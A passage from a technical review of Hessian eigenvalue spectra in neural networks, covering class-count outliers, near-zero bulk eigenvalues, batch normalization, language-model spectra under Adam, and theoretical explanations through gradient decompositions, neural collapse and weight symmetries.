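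They then simplified the data to two clouds of points in a plane, centered at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Networks with 18 to 434 parameters all had two isolated eigenvalues, and a network trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy also had isolated eigenvalues. When they widened the clouds until they overlapped, the top two eigenvalues grew by more than they varied across 5,000 random initializations. The size of the weights hardly changed, so larger weights alone cannot explain the growth. The large eigenvalues therefore seemed to depend on the data, while the number of eigenvalues near zero seemed to depend on the size of the network.

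Sagun and colleagues tested this in 2017 by varying the number of classes. They drew data from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 random clusters in 100 dimensions and trained networks with 4,000 to 5,500 parameters to tell the clusters apart. The ranked eigenvalues had a visible gap, and the number above it equaled the number of clusters. They also trained four networks of different sizes, with 10 to 70 hidden units, on the same 1,000 MNIST digits, and the upper end of the spectrum kept its shape.

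All four networks had about the same proportion of negative eigenvalues, which were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers. Training a small convolutional network with batches of 512 examples instead of 10 produced the same number of outliers, but they were larger.

### Full-size classifiers and batch normalization

These networks had thousands of parameters, while image classifiers in practical use had tens of millions. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) examined two standard convolutional networks, ResNet18 and the 28-million-parameter VGG11. They were trained on MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and the small color photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. The bulk and the outliers also appeared in these larger networks, with about one outlier per class. The outliers came from the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and most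 of the bulk came from the rest of the Hessian. Some eigenvalues were still negative after hundreds of passes through the data, even with a learning rate chosen from 100 candidates.

*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* tracked the spectrum through training in networks including a ResNet-32 with 460,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. At initialization, large negative eigenvalues dominated. They disappeared within the first 1% of training, or 400 steps for the ResNet-32. From then on, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero, which leaves at most 46 larger ones in the ResNet-32.

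The outliers stood much farther above the bulk without batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the current mini-batch. The researchers divided the largest eigenvalue by the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes. If there are K − 1 outliers, the K-th eigenvalue belongs to the bulk and the ratio is large. In the ResNet-32, the ratio was consistently much higher without batch normalization. Adding batch normalization to networks that lacked it, such as VGG, moved the outliers closer to the bulk, and removing it from ResNets made them larger.

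The researchers suspected that batch normalization speeds up training by suppressing outlier eigenvalues, so they also trained a ResNet-32 that normalized with the mean and variance of the whole dataset. Strong outliers reappeared and training became much slower. The largest eigenvalue was about the same as with mini-batch statistics, so it could not account for the slowdown by itself. The experiment fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers, because changing the statistics also changes the gradients.

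Papyan's VGG11 also had batch normalization, but its outliers were still clear. One possible reason is that Papyan's formulas assume each output depends on a single example. With batch normalization, that is true only if the mean and variance are fixed, which is close to the case in which the outliers reappeared.

### How much of the trace the outliers hold

The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, determines how much a small random change to the weights raises the loss near a minimum. In a network with p parameters, a random displacement of length r raises the loss by r²/(2p) times the trace on average. If a network with a million parameters has ten outlier eigenvalues of 10 and its other eigenvalues are all 0.0001, the outliers and the remaining eigenvalues each contribute about 100 to the trace.

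| | Ten outliers | Bulk of 999,990 | Outliers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of eigenvalues | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Sum (trace) | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Sum of squares | 1,000 | 0.01 | 99.999% |

The bulk contributes as much to the trace as the outliers do, because its eigenvalues are tiny but very numerous. It contributes almost nothing to the sum of squared eigenvalues. A few directions can therefore hold nearly all the curvature as measured by the sum of squares, but not as measured by the trace.

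The even split in the example is realistic. In a trained ResNet-32 without batch normalization, eigenvalues in a narrow band around zero contributed almost half of the sum of all the eigenvalues' absolute values, according to *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*.

Absolute values are safer when many eigenvalues are negative. For the ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the positive eigenvalues summed to 0.449 and the negative ones to -0.434, in the units of the smoothed spectrum. These nearly cancel, leaving a trace of 0.015, so outliers that held a tenth of the positive total would sum to three times the trace.

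This result also showed that negative eigenvalues are not always negligible after training. On ImageNet, totals based on squares, which give more weight to large eigenvalues, were 0.025 for the negative side and 0.036 for the positive side. On CIFAR-10, they were 0.025 and 0.179. The researchers suspected that earlier studies had found only tiny negative eigenvalues because their datasets were small. A network can reach almost zero loss on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet. This fits the decomposition of H, whose remainder shrinks as the errors do.

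### Reading a log-log spectrum

A language model's Hessian eigenvalues span so many orders of magnitude that a plot with linear axes shows little. Researchers therefore rank the positive eigenvalues from largest to smallest and plot eigenvalue against rank on logarithmic axes. A power law, λᵢ = c · i^(−α), then appears as a straight line with slope −α. When the rank rises tenfold, the eigenvalue falls by a factor of 10 if α = 1 and by a factor of 4.5 if α = 0.65. Multiplying the loss by a constant moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so researchers can shift curves from different models vertically to compare their shapes. Ten outliers of similar size above a bulk of much smaller eigenvalues would appear as a short, nearly flat segment at the left, followed by a drop.

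On logarithmic axes, the top eigenvalues take up much of the plot. In a model with 168 million parameters, the first 8,192 ranks span nearly half the width but contain only 0.005% of the eigenvalues. Negative eigenvalues have no logarithm, so they need a separate plot of their absolute values.

Some papers instead plot the density of eigenvalues (the number per unit of curvature), and fitting the density gives a different exponent. A rank exponent of α corresponds to a density that falls as λ^−(1 + 1/α), so a rank exponent of 0.65 corresponds to a density exponent of 2.54.

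For VGG11 on MNIST test images, the remainder's eigenvalues were almost perfectly symmetric about zero. Papyan estimated their density in two ways and fitted density exponents of 2.7 and 2.2, which correspond to rank exponents of 0.59 and 0.83. Both fits had an R² of 0.99, so a good straight-line fit on a log-log plot does not determine the exponent very precisely. These exponents are not directly comparable with fits to G or to the whole Hessian.

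### The head and tail of a language model's spectrum

A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. Meterez and colleagues studied a 168-million-parameter model with 12 layers and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They trained it with Adam on 3 billion tokens of web text, using batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences and tuning the learning rate for each batch size. They estimated the spectra of G and H, with and without Adam's preconditioner, after 10%, 50% and 100% of training.

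At batch sizes 1 and 64, the curve changes shape near rank 8,192, which divides it into a head and a tail. The eigenvectors in the head lie mostly in the unembedding layer, the final matrix that turns the model's internal vector into a score for every token. Meterez and colleagues found this by summing each eigenvector's squared entries within each type of layer. The unembedding layer has 8,192 × 1,024 = 8.4 million parameters, or about 5% of the total, so a random vector would have only about 5% of its squared length there.

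Meterez and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary sets the size of the head. The position of the break and the layer involved both support this, but the paper reports results for only one vocabulary size. Training the same model with a vocabulary of 4,096 or 16,384 tokens would show whether the break moves. The evidence on this point is stronger for small classifiers, where Sagun and colleagues varied the number of classes.

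Beyond the head, the eigenvectors spread over all layer types roughly in proportion to each type's parameter count, as random vectors would. The eigenvalues follow a power law with a fitted exponent of about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H, so between ranks 100,000 and 10 million they fall by a factor of about 83 for G but only 20 for H. The estimates for H are less certain because Lanczos cannot reach as far into H's tail.

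The difference between the two exponents has a large effect on the top eigenvalues' share of the trace. If all 168 million eigenvalues followed a single power law, the top 8,192 would make up about 40% of the trace with an exponent of 0.96, but only 3% with an exponent of 0.65. These percentages only illustrate how sensitive the share is to the exponent, because the real curves bend at the largest eigenvalues and the end of the tail can't be measured.

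The shape of the tail hardly depends on batch size or preconditioning. When Meterez and colleagues shifted the curves to meet at rank 1 million, the tails lined up across all three batch sizes, with and without preconditioning. The match was especially close for G. In the head, however, the concentration in the unembedding layer disappears at batch size 1,024.

The proposed explanation is that batch size changes how Adam's divisors, which track the size of each parameter's recent gradients, relate to the curvature. With small batches, those gradients are mostly noise. For cross-entropy, the variance of this noise is roughly proportional to the curvature, so Adam in effect divides by the square root of the curvature. Curvatures of 10,000 and 1 along two parameters then become 100 and 1. With very large batches, the divisor can become proportional to the curvature, and the difference between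 the two parameters disappears.

This can work only if the sharp directions line up with individual parameters. Meterez and colleagues expect them to line up in the unembedding layer because of neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier's internal vectors to gather into one tight cluster per class.

The match between G and H also varies with batch size. Without preconditioning, their heads agree at every batch size, and their tails agree best at 1,024. With preconditioning, they agree best in the head at batch sizes 1 and 64, but in the tail at 1,024, where H has extreme outliers that G lacks.

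**Training time.** All the spectra changed little between the halfway point and the end of training. Meterez and colleagues saw signs that curvature rose again as the learning rate decayed. Both can be true, because even doubling the top eigenvalue is a small shift on an axis that covers six orders of magnitude.

### Large negative eigenvalues in language models

In the preconditioned Hessian, the most negative eigenvalues are about as large in magnitude as the most positive ones at batch size 64, and considerably larger at 1,024. The eigenvectors of these negative eigenvalues lie almost entirely in the "mlp.up" matrices. Each transformer layer contains a small two-layer network called an MLP, and its mlp.up matrix feeds the layer's input to the MLP's hidden neurons. At batch size 1,024, the eigenvectors of the Hessian's extreme positive outliers also lie in these matrices.

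Meterez and colleagues suspect that nearly dead neurons, which respond to very few tokens, cause the large negative curvatures that appear after preconditioning. While such a neuron is inactive, its incoming weights receive no gradient, and Adam's running average of their squared gradients decays toward zero. The preconditioner then divides by a very small number, which can make an unremarkable curvature very large. For example, a curvature of −0.0001 becomes −0.1 if the divisor is 0.001, but −100 if the divisor has shrunk to 0.000001.

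A rare token can have the same effect on its own embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. In this model, Adam's average covers about the last 1% of training. If a token has been absent for longer than that, the divisor for its embedding is tiny when it returns, and the first new gradient can cause an outsized step. Meterez and colleagues saw such spikes when they froze the preconditioner and trained on a quadratic approximation of the loss. Nearly every run diverged after a single spike until they removed the 1% of sequences with the most extreme preconditioned curvature.

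The spikes show that very small divisors occur, but not that the neurons behind the negative eigenvalues are nearly dead. Checking how often those neurons are active would be a more direct test. The hypothesis also explains only the size of the eigenvalues, because rescaling by positive numbers cannot change how many are negative. The negative curvature must already be present in the unscaled Hessian.

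Granziol and Juarev found extremely large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They measured the Hessian without a preconditioner, so Adam's divisors cannot explain these eigenvalues either. The researchers interpret the negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model has not memorized the test text, because the loss still has directions of steep descent, and suggest a possible connection with hallucination.

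The measurement is too limited to support that interpretation. The test text was WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it relates to the model's training data. If the two differ, the model may not be near a minimum of the loss on the test text, and negative curvature would not be surprising. The run also used only ten Lanczos steps, which give only a rough outline of the spectrum.

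Granziol and Juarev lacked the computing resources to repeat the measurement with different amounts of data. They did so for the much smaller Pythia-160M, where using thirty times as much text did not meaningfully change the spectrum.

*WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports widespread negative curvature in a billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model trained to work with weights rounded to 1, 2 or 3 bits. After 80,000 steps, the transformer layers had similar numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, while most of the embedding layer's eigenvalues were zero or positive.

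| Precision of the weights | Largest eigenvalue magnitude | Eigenvalues within 0.001 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 6 | 41% |
| 2 bits | 2 | 55% |
| 1 bit | Below 1 | 63% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models had settled in flat regions around saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Rounding makes the loss jump, so training with it requires an approximate gradient. The result may therefore not carry over to ordinary language models. The percentages depend on the cutoff of 0.001, so they do not conflict with the 99.99% of eigenvalues near zero in image classifiers.

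### Where "one outlier per class" holds

The rule works best for small classifiers whose data form one compact cluster per class. Even there, the count depends on the cutoff used to separate outliers from the other eigenvalues. Sagun and colleagues compared several cutoffs, including the largest difference and the largest ratio between neighboring eigenvalues. Some counts differed from the number of classes by one, and others by much more. For one network with five classes, the largest difference gave 2 outliers and the largest ratio gave 17.

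Arjevani (2026) studies these small networks theoretically in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, which reuses the title of the 2016 paper. Arjevani finds k − 1 outliers for k Gaussian clusters, but two clusters give two outliers rather than one, so the rule is only accurate to within one even in this idealized setting.

The remaining eigenvalues also have structure. Arjevani analyzes a nearby, more symmetric version of the problem in which, with k clusters, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero (29 for 15 clusters). Traces of this structure remain in the original network as smaller groups of eigenvalues between the outliers and zero. The number of groups does not depend on the number of classes.

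In larger image classifiers, Papyan's results support the rule for up to 100 classes, but batch normalization can pull the outliers so close to the bulk that few can be distinguished. The language model follows the rule only loosely. At small and medium batch sizes, its spectrum changes near the 8,192nd eigenvalue, but the head declines gradually, with no clear gap before the tail. At the largest batch size, the part of the head associated with the vocabulary disappears.

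The rule doesn't apply to regression, which has no classes, but outliers still occur. Arjevani trained a network on d independent Gaussian inputs to predict the sum of the positive ones, with squared error as the loss. Although the network has a single output, the number of outliers grows in proportion to d.

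## Why there are few large eigenvalues and many near zero

The outliers in a classifier's spectrum come from the Gauss-Newton matrix G. For cross-entropy, G is an average of outer products of gradients. Each outer product has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so G has few large eigenvalues if the gradients lie mostly along a few shared directions. In a classifier, these directions correspond to the labels. Many eigenvalues are near zero because most changes to the weights barely alter the network's outputs.

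### A model with two nonzero eigenvalues

Gur-Ari and colleagues illustrate the outliers with a softmax classifier that has no hidden layers. Each class y has a weight vector θ_y with d entries, and its logit for input x is θ_y · x. In the simplest version there are two classes. Every example of class 1 is the same unit vector μ₁, and every example of class 2 is the same unit vector μ₂, at right angles to μ₁. The loss is then

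L = ½ log(1 + e^(−a)) + ½ log(1 + e^(−b)), where a = (θ₁ − θ₂) · μ₁ and b = (θ₂ − θ₁) · μ₂

Here a and b are the margins by which the correct logit exceeds the wrong one. The model has 2d parameters, but the loss depends only on these two numbers. Adding the same vector to θ₁ and θ₂ changes neither margin, which gives d flat directions. Changing θ₁ − θ₂ in a direction perpendicular to both μ₁ and μ₂ also changes neither, which gives another d − 2 flat directions.

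To get the Hessian, let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct class for the two kinds of example. The second derivative of log(1 + e^(−a)) in a is q₁(1 − q₁), and the gradient of a in the parameters (θ₁, θ₂) is u = (μ₁, −μ₁). For b, the gradient is v = (−μ₂, μ₂). Both margins are linear in the parameters, so there is no remainder, and

H = ½ q₁(1 − q₁) uuᵀ + ½ q₂(1 − q₂) vvᵀ

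The vectors u and v are orthogonal and have squared length 2. They are therefore eigenvectors, with eigenvalues q₁(1 − q₁) and q₂(1 − q₂). The other 2d − 2 eigenvalues are exactly zero, which is 1,998 out of 2,000 when d = 1,000. The two nonzero eigenvalues are 0.25 when the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.5, and 0.09 when that probability reaches 0.9. Late in training they shrink as 1/(ηt), where t is the number of steps.

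When Gur-Ari and colleagues scattered the examples slightly around μ₁ and μ₂, the two large eigenvalues remained and small nonzero ones appeared in the bulk.

With K classes, the same model has K(K − 1) nonzero eigenvalues, but K of them come to dominate during training. Suppose, for example, that there are ten classes with orthogonal examples, and the model assigns probability q to the correct class and splits the rest equally among the other nine. Each class then has one eigenvector that raises the correct logit relative to all the wrong ones, with eigenvalue q(1 − q)/9. Each class also has eight eigenvectors that raise some wrong logits relative to others, with eigenvalue (1 − q)/90.

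| Probability of the correct class | Ten "right against wrong" eigenvalues | Eighty "wrong against wrong" eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (guessing) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.0056 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| 0.99 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |

All ninety eigenvalues start out equal. As the model becomes confident, the ratio between the two groups grows toward ten, the number of classes.

### Sorting gradients by true class and would-be class

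Deep networks have a similar structure, according to Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*. Each example contributes K gradients to G, one for every label it could have had. A photograph of a cat contributes its ordinary gradient, the gradient it would have if its label were "dog", and so on. If g_{i,c′} is the gradient of example i with would-be label c′, and q_{i,c′} is the probability that the network assigns to that label, then

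G = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c′ q_{i,c′} g_{i,c′} g_{i,c′}ᵀ

Papyan sorts these gradients into K² groups by true class and would-be label. A cross-class mean is the weighted average of one group, such as cats labeled as dogs. A class mean is the average of one true class's cross-class means over all the wrong labels, such as cats labeled as anything but cats. G then splits exactly into four terms.

| Term of G | What it contains | Most nonzero eigenvalues it can have | Part of G's spectrum |
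|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Outer products of the class means | K | Outliers |
| Cross-class | Scatter of the cross-class means around their class mean | K(K − 2) | A smaller group |
| Within-group | Scatter of individual gradients around their group's mean | Limited mainly by the number of examples | Bulk |
| Correct-label | Outer products of each class's mean ordinary gradient | K | Nothing visible, because these means are near zero after training |

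In the ten-class model above, all examples of a class are identical, so the within-group term is zero. The cross-class term produces the eighty smaller eigenvalues. The class term accounts for most of the size of the ten larger ones, and the correct-label term adds a little along the same directions.

Papyan (2019) points out in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* that the class means produce outliers because G averages the outer products of gradients without first subtracting their mean. The numbers 9.9, 10 and 10.1 have a variance of only 0.007, but their mean square is about 100. Similarly, gradients that cluster tightly around a point far from zero give G a large eigenvalue in the direction of that point.

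The four-way split is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any network and any sorting of the examples. The empirical claim is that the class means are long compared with the scatter around them. To test this, Papyan trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with 136 images per class and removed the terms from G one at a time. On a logarithmic axis, the spectrum had three separate parts. Removing the class term eliminated the ten outliers, removing the cross-class term eliminated a small group of eigenvalues, and removing the within-group term eliminated the main bulk. Removing the correct-label term had no clear effect.

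In this network, the cross-class group lay below the bulk, although Papyan's general scheme places it between the bulk and the outliers. The group is easy to miss in a plot with ordinary axes. Longer training separated it from the bulk, and more training data made the two merge.

In 2019, Papyan ran a stronger test by predicting the sizes of the outliers without computing any eigenvectors of G. The nonzero eigenvalues of the class term are the same as those of a K × K matrix of dot products between class means. Papyan compared them with the top K eigenvalues of G for three architectures, three datasets and training sets of 10 to 5,000 images per class. The predictions were slightly too low because the other terms can only add to G's eigenvalues.

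Two experiments by Gur-Ari and colleagues confirm that the labels determine the number of large eigenvalues. When they relabeled the MNIST digits as odd or even, only two large eigenvalues remained, although the images still formed ten clusters. When they shuffled the ten labels at random, the network memorized them and the Hessian still had ten large eigenvalues.

Papyan found that the cross-class means in ImageNet networks first clustered by would-be class, then switched to clustering by true class around epoch 10 in VGG16 and epoch 18 in ResNet50. The early clustering may follow from the formula for a would-be gradient, Jᵀ(q − e_c′). Before the network can tell the classes apart, J and q are similar for all of them, so the gradients differ mainly in the would-be label, c′.

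The decomposition describes where the outliers are but does not explain why the class means become so long. It also explains little about regression, where outliers occur without classes. For a language model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the cross-class group could have up to 67 million nonzero eigenvalues, or 40% of the total in the 168-million-parameter model described earlier. There is little reason to expect a group that large to be separate from the tail.

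### Why there are sometimes K − 1 outliers

In the two-class model, the two nonzero eigenvalues are equal when both classes fit equally well. Adding a bias to each logit makes them unequal. If the correct class has probability q for both kinds of example, the eigenvalues become 3q(1 − q) and q(1 − q).

A bias acts like an extra input that equals 1 for every example. The two classes' gradients push the weights on this input in opposite directions, so these contributions cancel in the average of the gradients and add up in their difference. The difference is the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, and the average, which is the full gradient, is the eigenvector with the smaller one. A larger shared input widens the gap between the eigenvalues. Raising it from 1 to 3 increases their ratio from 3 to 19. In simulations with more classes, Gur-Ari and colleagues found K − 1 large eigenvalues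 and one smaller one.

*Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (Liao and Kyrillidis, 2026) describes the top subspace of deep networks in a similar way. Let g_c be the average ordinary gradient over the examples of class c. The full gradient g is a weighted average of these class gradients, so the K centered class gradients g_c − g have a weighted sum of zero and span at most K − 1 directions.

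Papyan's class means use wrong labels and the centered class gradients use the correct ones, but the two are closely related. For any example, the K would-be gradients, weighted by the network's probabilities, sum to zero:

Σ_c′ q_c′ Jᵀ(q − e_c′) = Jᵀ(q − q) = 0

The weighted wrong-label gradients therefore sum to the negative of the weighted correct-label gradient, so Papyan's class means span the same subspace as the class-averaged ordinary gradients, weighted by the probability of the correct class. Liao and Kyrillidis also prove that dropping these weights tilts the subspace only slightly if the scatter within each class is small compared with the class gradients. Centering then removes one direction, that of the full gradient. In the two networks where they compared lengths, the full gradient was much shorter than the class gradients, so the direction removed was the weakest of the K.

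The centered class gradients span nearly the same subspace as the top nine Hessian eigenvectors in two of the three ten-class networks tested. The subspace overlap was close to 1 in a two-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. It was only about 0.6 in a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalization, also trained on CIFAR-10, which is still far above chance but leaves about 40% of the squared length unaccounted for.

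The third network also had no clear gap between outliers and bulk, so the top nine eigenvectors don't stand out in its spectrum. It differs from the second in both depth and batch normalization, so either could have caused the mismatch. Batch normalization is a plausible candidate because it pulled the outliers toward the bulk in other networks. Liao and Kyrillidis leave open why the centered class gradients identify the top subspace and why its eigenvalues separate from the bulk.

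### A derivation from neural collapse

The class means may be large because of neural collapse, in which a trained classifier's internal vectors cluster by class. This can happen in earlier layers as well as the last. Garrod and Keating (2026) derive the outliers from this clustering in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*.

Their model covers the last L layers of a network, which are linear and at least K units wide, where K is the number of classes. They treat the features entering these layers as free variables, assuming that the earlier layers are flexible enough to give each training example any features. They also assume that the classes have equal numbers of examples, that the loss is squared error with a small penalty on the size of the weights and features, and that training has reached a global minimum. At such a minimum, all examples of a class have identical features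 in each layer, and the K class means are orthogonal and equally long.

Consider one of these layers, with input features h, and let A be the product of the weight matrices after it. Changing the layer's weight matrix by Δ changes the output by AΔh. The output is linear in this layer's weights, so the remainder is zero, and the layer's Hessian is

H_layer = AᵀA ⊗ average(hhᵀ)

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, whose eigenvalues are all the products of one eigenvalue from each factor. After collapse, the average of hhᵀ has K equal nonzero eigenvalues, with the class means as eigenvectors. AᵀA also has K equal nonzero eigenvalues, with the class means of the next layer as eigenvectors. The layer's Hessian therefore has K² equal nonzero eigenvalues. In a layer of 100 × 100 weights trained on ten classes, 100 of the 10,000 eigenvalues are nonzero.

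Under squared error, the class and cross-class terms contribute K and K(K − 1) of these eigenvalues, but all are the same size, so they don't divide into outliers and a group of smaller eigenvalues. The division reappears with cross-entropy, where Garrod and Keating find, for ten classes and a very small penalty, one eigenvalue of relative size 1, nine of size 0.9 and 71 of size 0.1. The gap between the top ten and the rest is roughly tenfold, as in the simple softmax model.

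Extending the result from one layer to the full Hessian requires stronger assumptions. The number of collapsed layers must grow without limit while the number of earlier layers stays fixed, and the blocks of the Hessian must have comparable sizes. The theorem therefore describes a network in which almost every layer has collapsed. For ReLU layers, the proof covers nonnegative collapsed features, which a ReLU leaves unchanged. Collapse is not the global minimum for ReLU networks, although training often leads to it.

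Garrod and Keating tested the predictions on MNIST, using a ResNet-20 with extra fully connected layers on top. For one of these layers, the predicted eigenvectors closely matched the measured ones, and the expected 100 outliers appeared. The match was noisier when the added layers used ReLUs and ordinary weight decay. These results support the layer formula near the output, but they don't test the claim about the full Hessian.

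The theorem applies only at the end of training, but the outliers in the experiment appeared early, so outliers can form without complete collapse. The theorem also doesn't cover the 168-million-parameter language model, because the model's layers are too narrow. Its vocabulary has eight times as many tokens as its internal vectors have entries.

### Symmetries and the near-zero eigenvalues

*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) attributes most of the near-zero eigenvalues to changes in one layer that another layer can cancel. For example, in the two-weight network f = w₂w₁x, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged. When both weights and the input equal 1 and the loss is squared error, G has eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1), which raises one weight and lowers the other.

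A linear network with two weight matrices, f = W₂W₁x, has many more flat directions, because multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. With N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs, the network has N² + NC parameters and N² independent flat directions, so only NC eigenvalues of G can be nonzero. Researchers already knew this count. Kühn and Rosenow add explicit formulas for the flat directions and test whether they persist in nonlinear networks.

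The analysis starts from the linear network and introduces the ReLU gradually. Each hidden unit multiplies negative inputs by 1 − ε, so ε = 0 gives a linear network and ε = 1 gives a standard ReLU. Along directions that were flat in the linear network, the outputs change at a rate proportional to ε. G depends on the square of this rate, so the eigenvalues for these directions rise only as ε².

In a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, G has 60 nonzero eigenvalues at ε = 0 and 400 that are exactly zero. At ε = 1, 20 of the 400 are still zero, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Most of the others remain small, and their eigenvectors lie almost entirely in the subspace that was flat in the linear network. There are also three large eigenvalues beyond the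 original 60, because ReLU outputs are never negative, which gives the gradients of the network's outputs a nonzero mean that is not subtracted when computing G.

Kühn and Rosenow trained a ReLU network with three weight matrices and 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10. They rescaled the images so that 100 input directions had equal variance and the rest had much less. Adding a constant to all ten logits doesn't change the softmax output, so there are only nine effective outputs, and the corresponding linear network has 100 × 9 = 900 directions of high curvature. The top 900 eigenvectors of the ReLU network's Hessian were almost orthogonal to the linear network's flat subspace, except for nine outliers that lay partly inside it. The eigenvectors after the 900th lay almost entirely in the flat subspace.

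A random vector would have about 0.998 of its squared length in the flat subspace, so the near-absence of the top eigenvectors is more informative than the presence of the rest. Still, the remaining eigenvectors lie in the flat subspace more fully than chance predicts. The first 5,000 eigenvectors account for 95% of the 900 high-curvature directions, and the other 405,880 share the last 5%. On average, only 0.01% of their squared length lies outside the flat subspace, about a twentieth of the 0.2% expected by chance.

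Exact cancellation between layers accounts for 383,232 of the 409,980 flat directions. The other 26,748 come from input directions with little variance, where changes in the weights have little effect on the loss on this dataset.

The symmetry argument applies to G, but most of the bulk in the full Hessian of VGG11 came from the remainder. In the two-weight network with a target of 1 and w₁ = w₂ = w, G is still zero along (1, −1), but the remainder contributes a curvature of 1 − w². This is −0.1 if the output is 1.1, and +0.1 if it is 0.9. Symmetries explain why G contributes almost nothing in most directions, and the remaining errors can produce small curvatures of either sign there. The approximation is also less accurate in deeper networks. In a version of the small experiment with three weight matrices, the top eigenvectors overlapped more with the flat subspace.

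### Rank bounds and random matrices

A simpler reason for many of the zero eigenvalues is that the network has far more parameters than training examples. With softmax and cross-entropy over K classes, each example adds at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues to G, so N examples add at most N(K − 1). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes, so G has at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues. For VGG11, which has 28 million parameters, at least 98.4% of G's eigenvalues are therefore exactly zero, whatever the network has learned. Papyan also attributes the concentration at zero to this imbalance between examples and parameters.

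The same bound doesn't restrict the network that Kühn and Rosenow trained on CIFAR-10, because it allows 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues for the full training set and the network has only 410,880 parameters. It doesn't help with language models either, because they have far more training tokens than parameters. The count for linear networks, NC, does not depend on the number of examples, but it is exact only without ReLUs. Neither bound limits the remainder or predicts how small the nonzero eigenvalues will be.

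Random-matrix accounts predict the shape of the bulk, not the number of zeros. Papyan describes a 2017 account by Pennington and Bahri that models G as the covariance matrix of random data and the remainder as a symmetric matrix of random entries. The eigenvalues of the second matrix follow the semicircle law, which is symmetric about zero and has sharp edges. In VGG11, the remainder's spectrum was almost perfectly symmetric, but its density fell off as a power law, with no sharp edge.

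Random entries also contain no information about classes. Some later models add outliers to a random bulk, and others derive the outliers from simplified data. Garrod and Keating object that these models either allow any number of outliers or fail to separate the K largest from the smaller group.

None of these accounts predicts the exponents of the power-law tails in the language model's spectrum. The variances of the inputs may partly explain them. In Kühn and Rosenow's CIFAR-10 network, the sharp transition at rank 900 appeared only after they equalized the variance of the main input directions. With the original variances, which cover a wide range, the transition was gradual.

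## How much the top eigenvectors change during training

The top subspace can stay fixed while the eigenvectors inside it rotate. In small image classifiers trained with SGD, the subspace changes little after the first hundred or so steps. Individual eigenvectors are less stable, and under Adam the leading one can end up almost unrelated to its earlier direction.

Suppose H has eigenvalues 10.01, 9.99 and 1 along three coordinate axes, so the 2×2 block for the first two axes has rows (10.01, 0) and (0, 9.99). If training changes these rows to (10, 0.01) and (0.01, 10), no entry of H changes by more than 0.01 and the eigenvalues stay the same, but the top two eigenvectors turn by 45 degrees. The plane they span does not change. The loss curves almost equally in every direction in that plane, so a tiny change in H is enough to change which two directions are the eigenvectors.

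The Davis–Kahan theorem makes this precise. Let H and H′ be the Hessians at two points in training, and let φ be the largest angle between their top subspaces of dimension k. Then

sin φ ≤ ‖H′ − H‖ / (λₖ − λ′ₖ₊₁)

if the denominator is positive. The numerator is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the change in H. The denominator is the gap between the smallest eigenvalue inside the top subspace of H and the largest one outside the top subspace of H′. A subspace therefore turns little if H changes little compared with this gap. In the example, the change has size 0.014. For the top eigenvector alone, the gap is 0.02 and the bound is 0.71, exactly the sine of 45 degrees. For the plane, the gap is about 9, so no change of this size could tilt it by more than 0.1 degrees.

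Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that needs only the gap in H itself, at the price of a factor of two. In terms of subspace overlap, it gives

1 − overlap ≤ 4 ‖H′ − H‖² / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)²

Both versions are upper limits. A small gap allows fast rotation but doesn't force it.

### The top ten directions and the next ten

Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much the top subspace at one training step overlaps with the top subspace at later steps. They used three networks with ten classes: a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. From about step 100 onward, the subspace spanned by the top ten eigenvectors overlapped substantially with the top-ten subspace at later steps, even when the interval between the two was much longer than the training before it. The overlap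 for the next ten eigenvectors fell quickly, no matter how late in training the measurement began.

The gap between the outliers and the eigenvalues below them can explain the difference, since the eigenvalues ranked 11 to 20 have close neighbors in the bulk. Slow movement of the weights cannot explain it, because both sets of directions come from the same runs.

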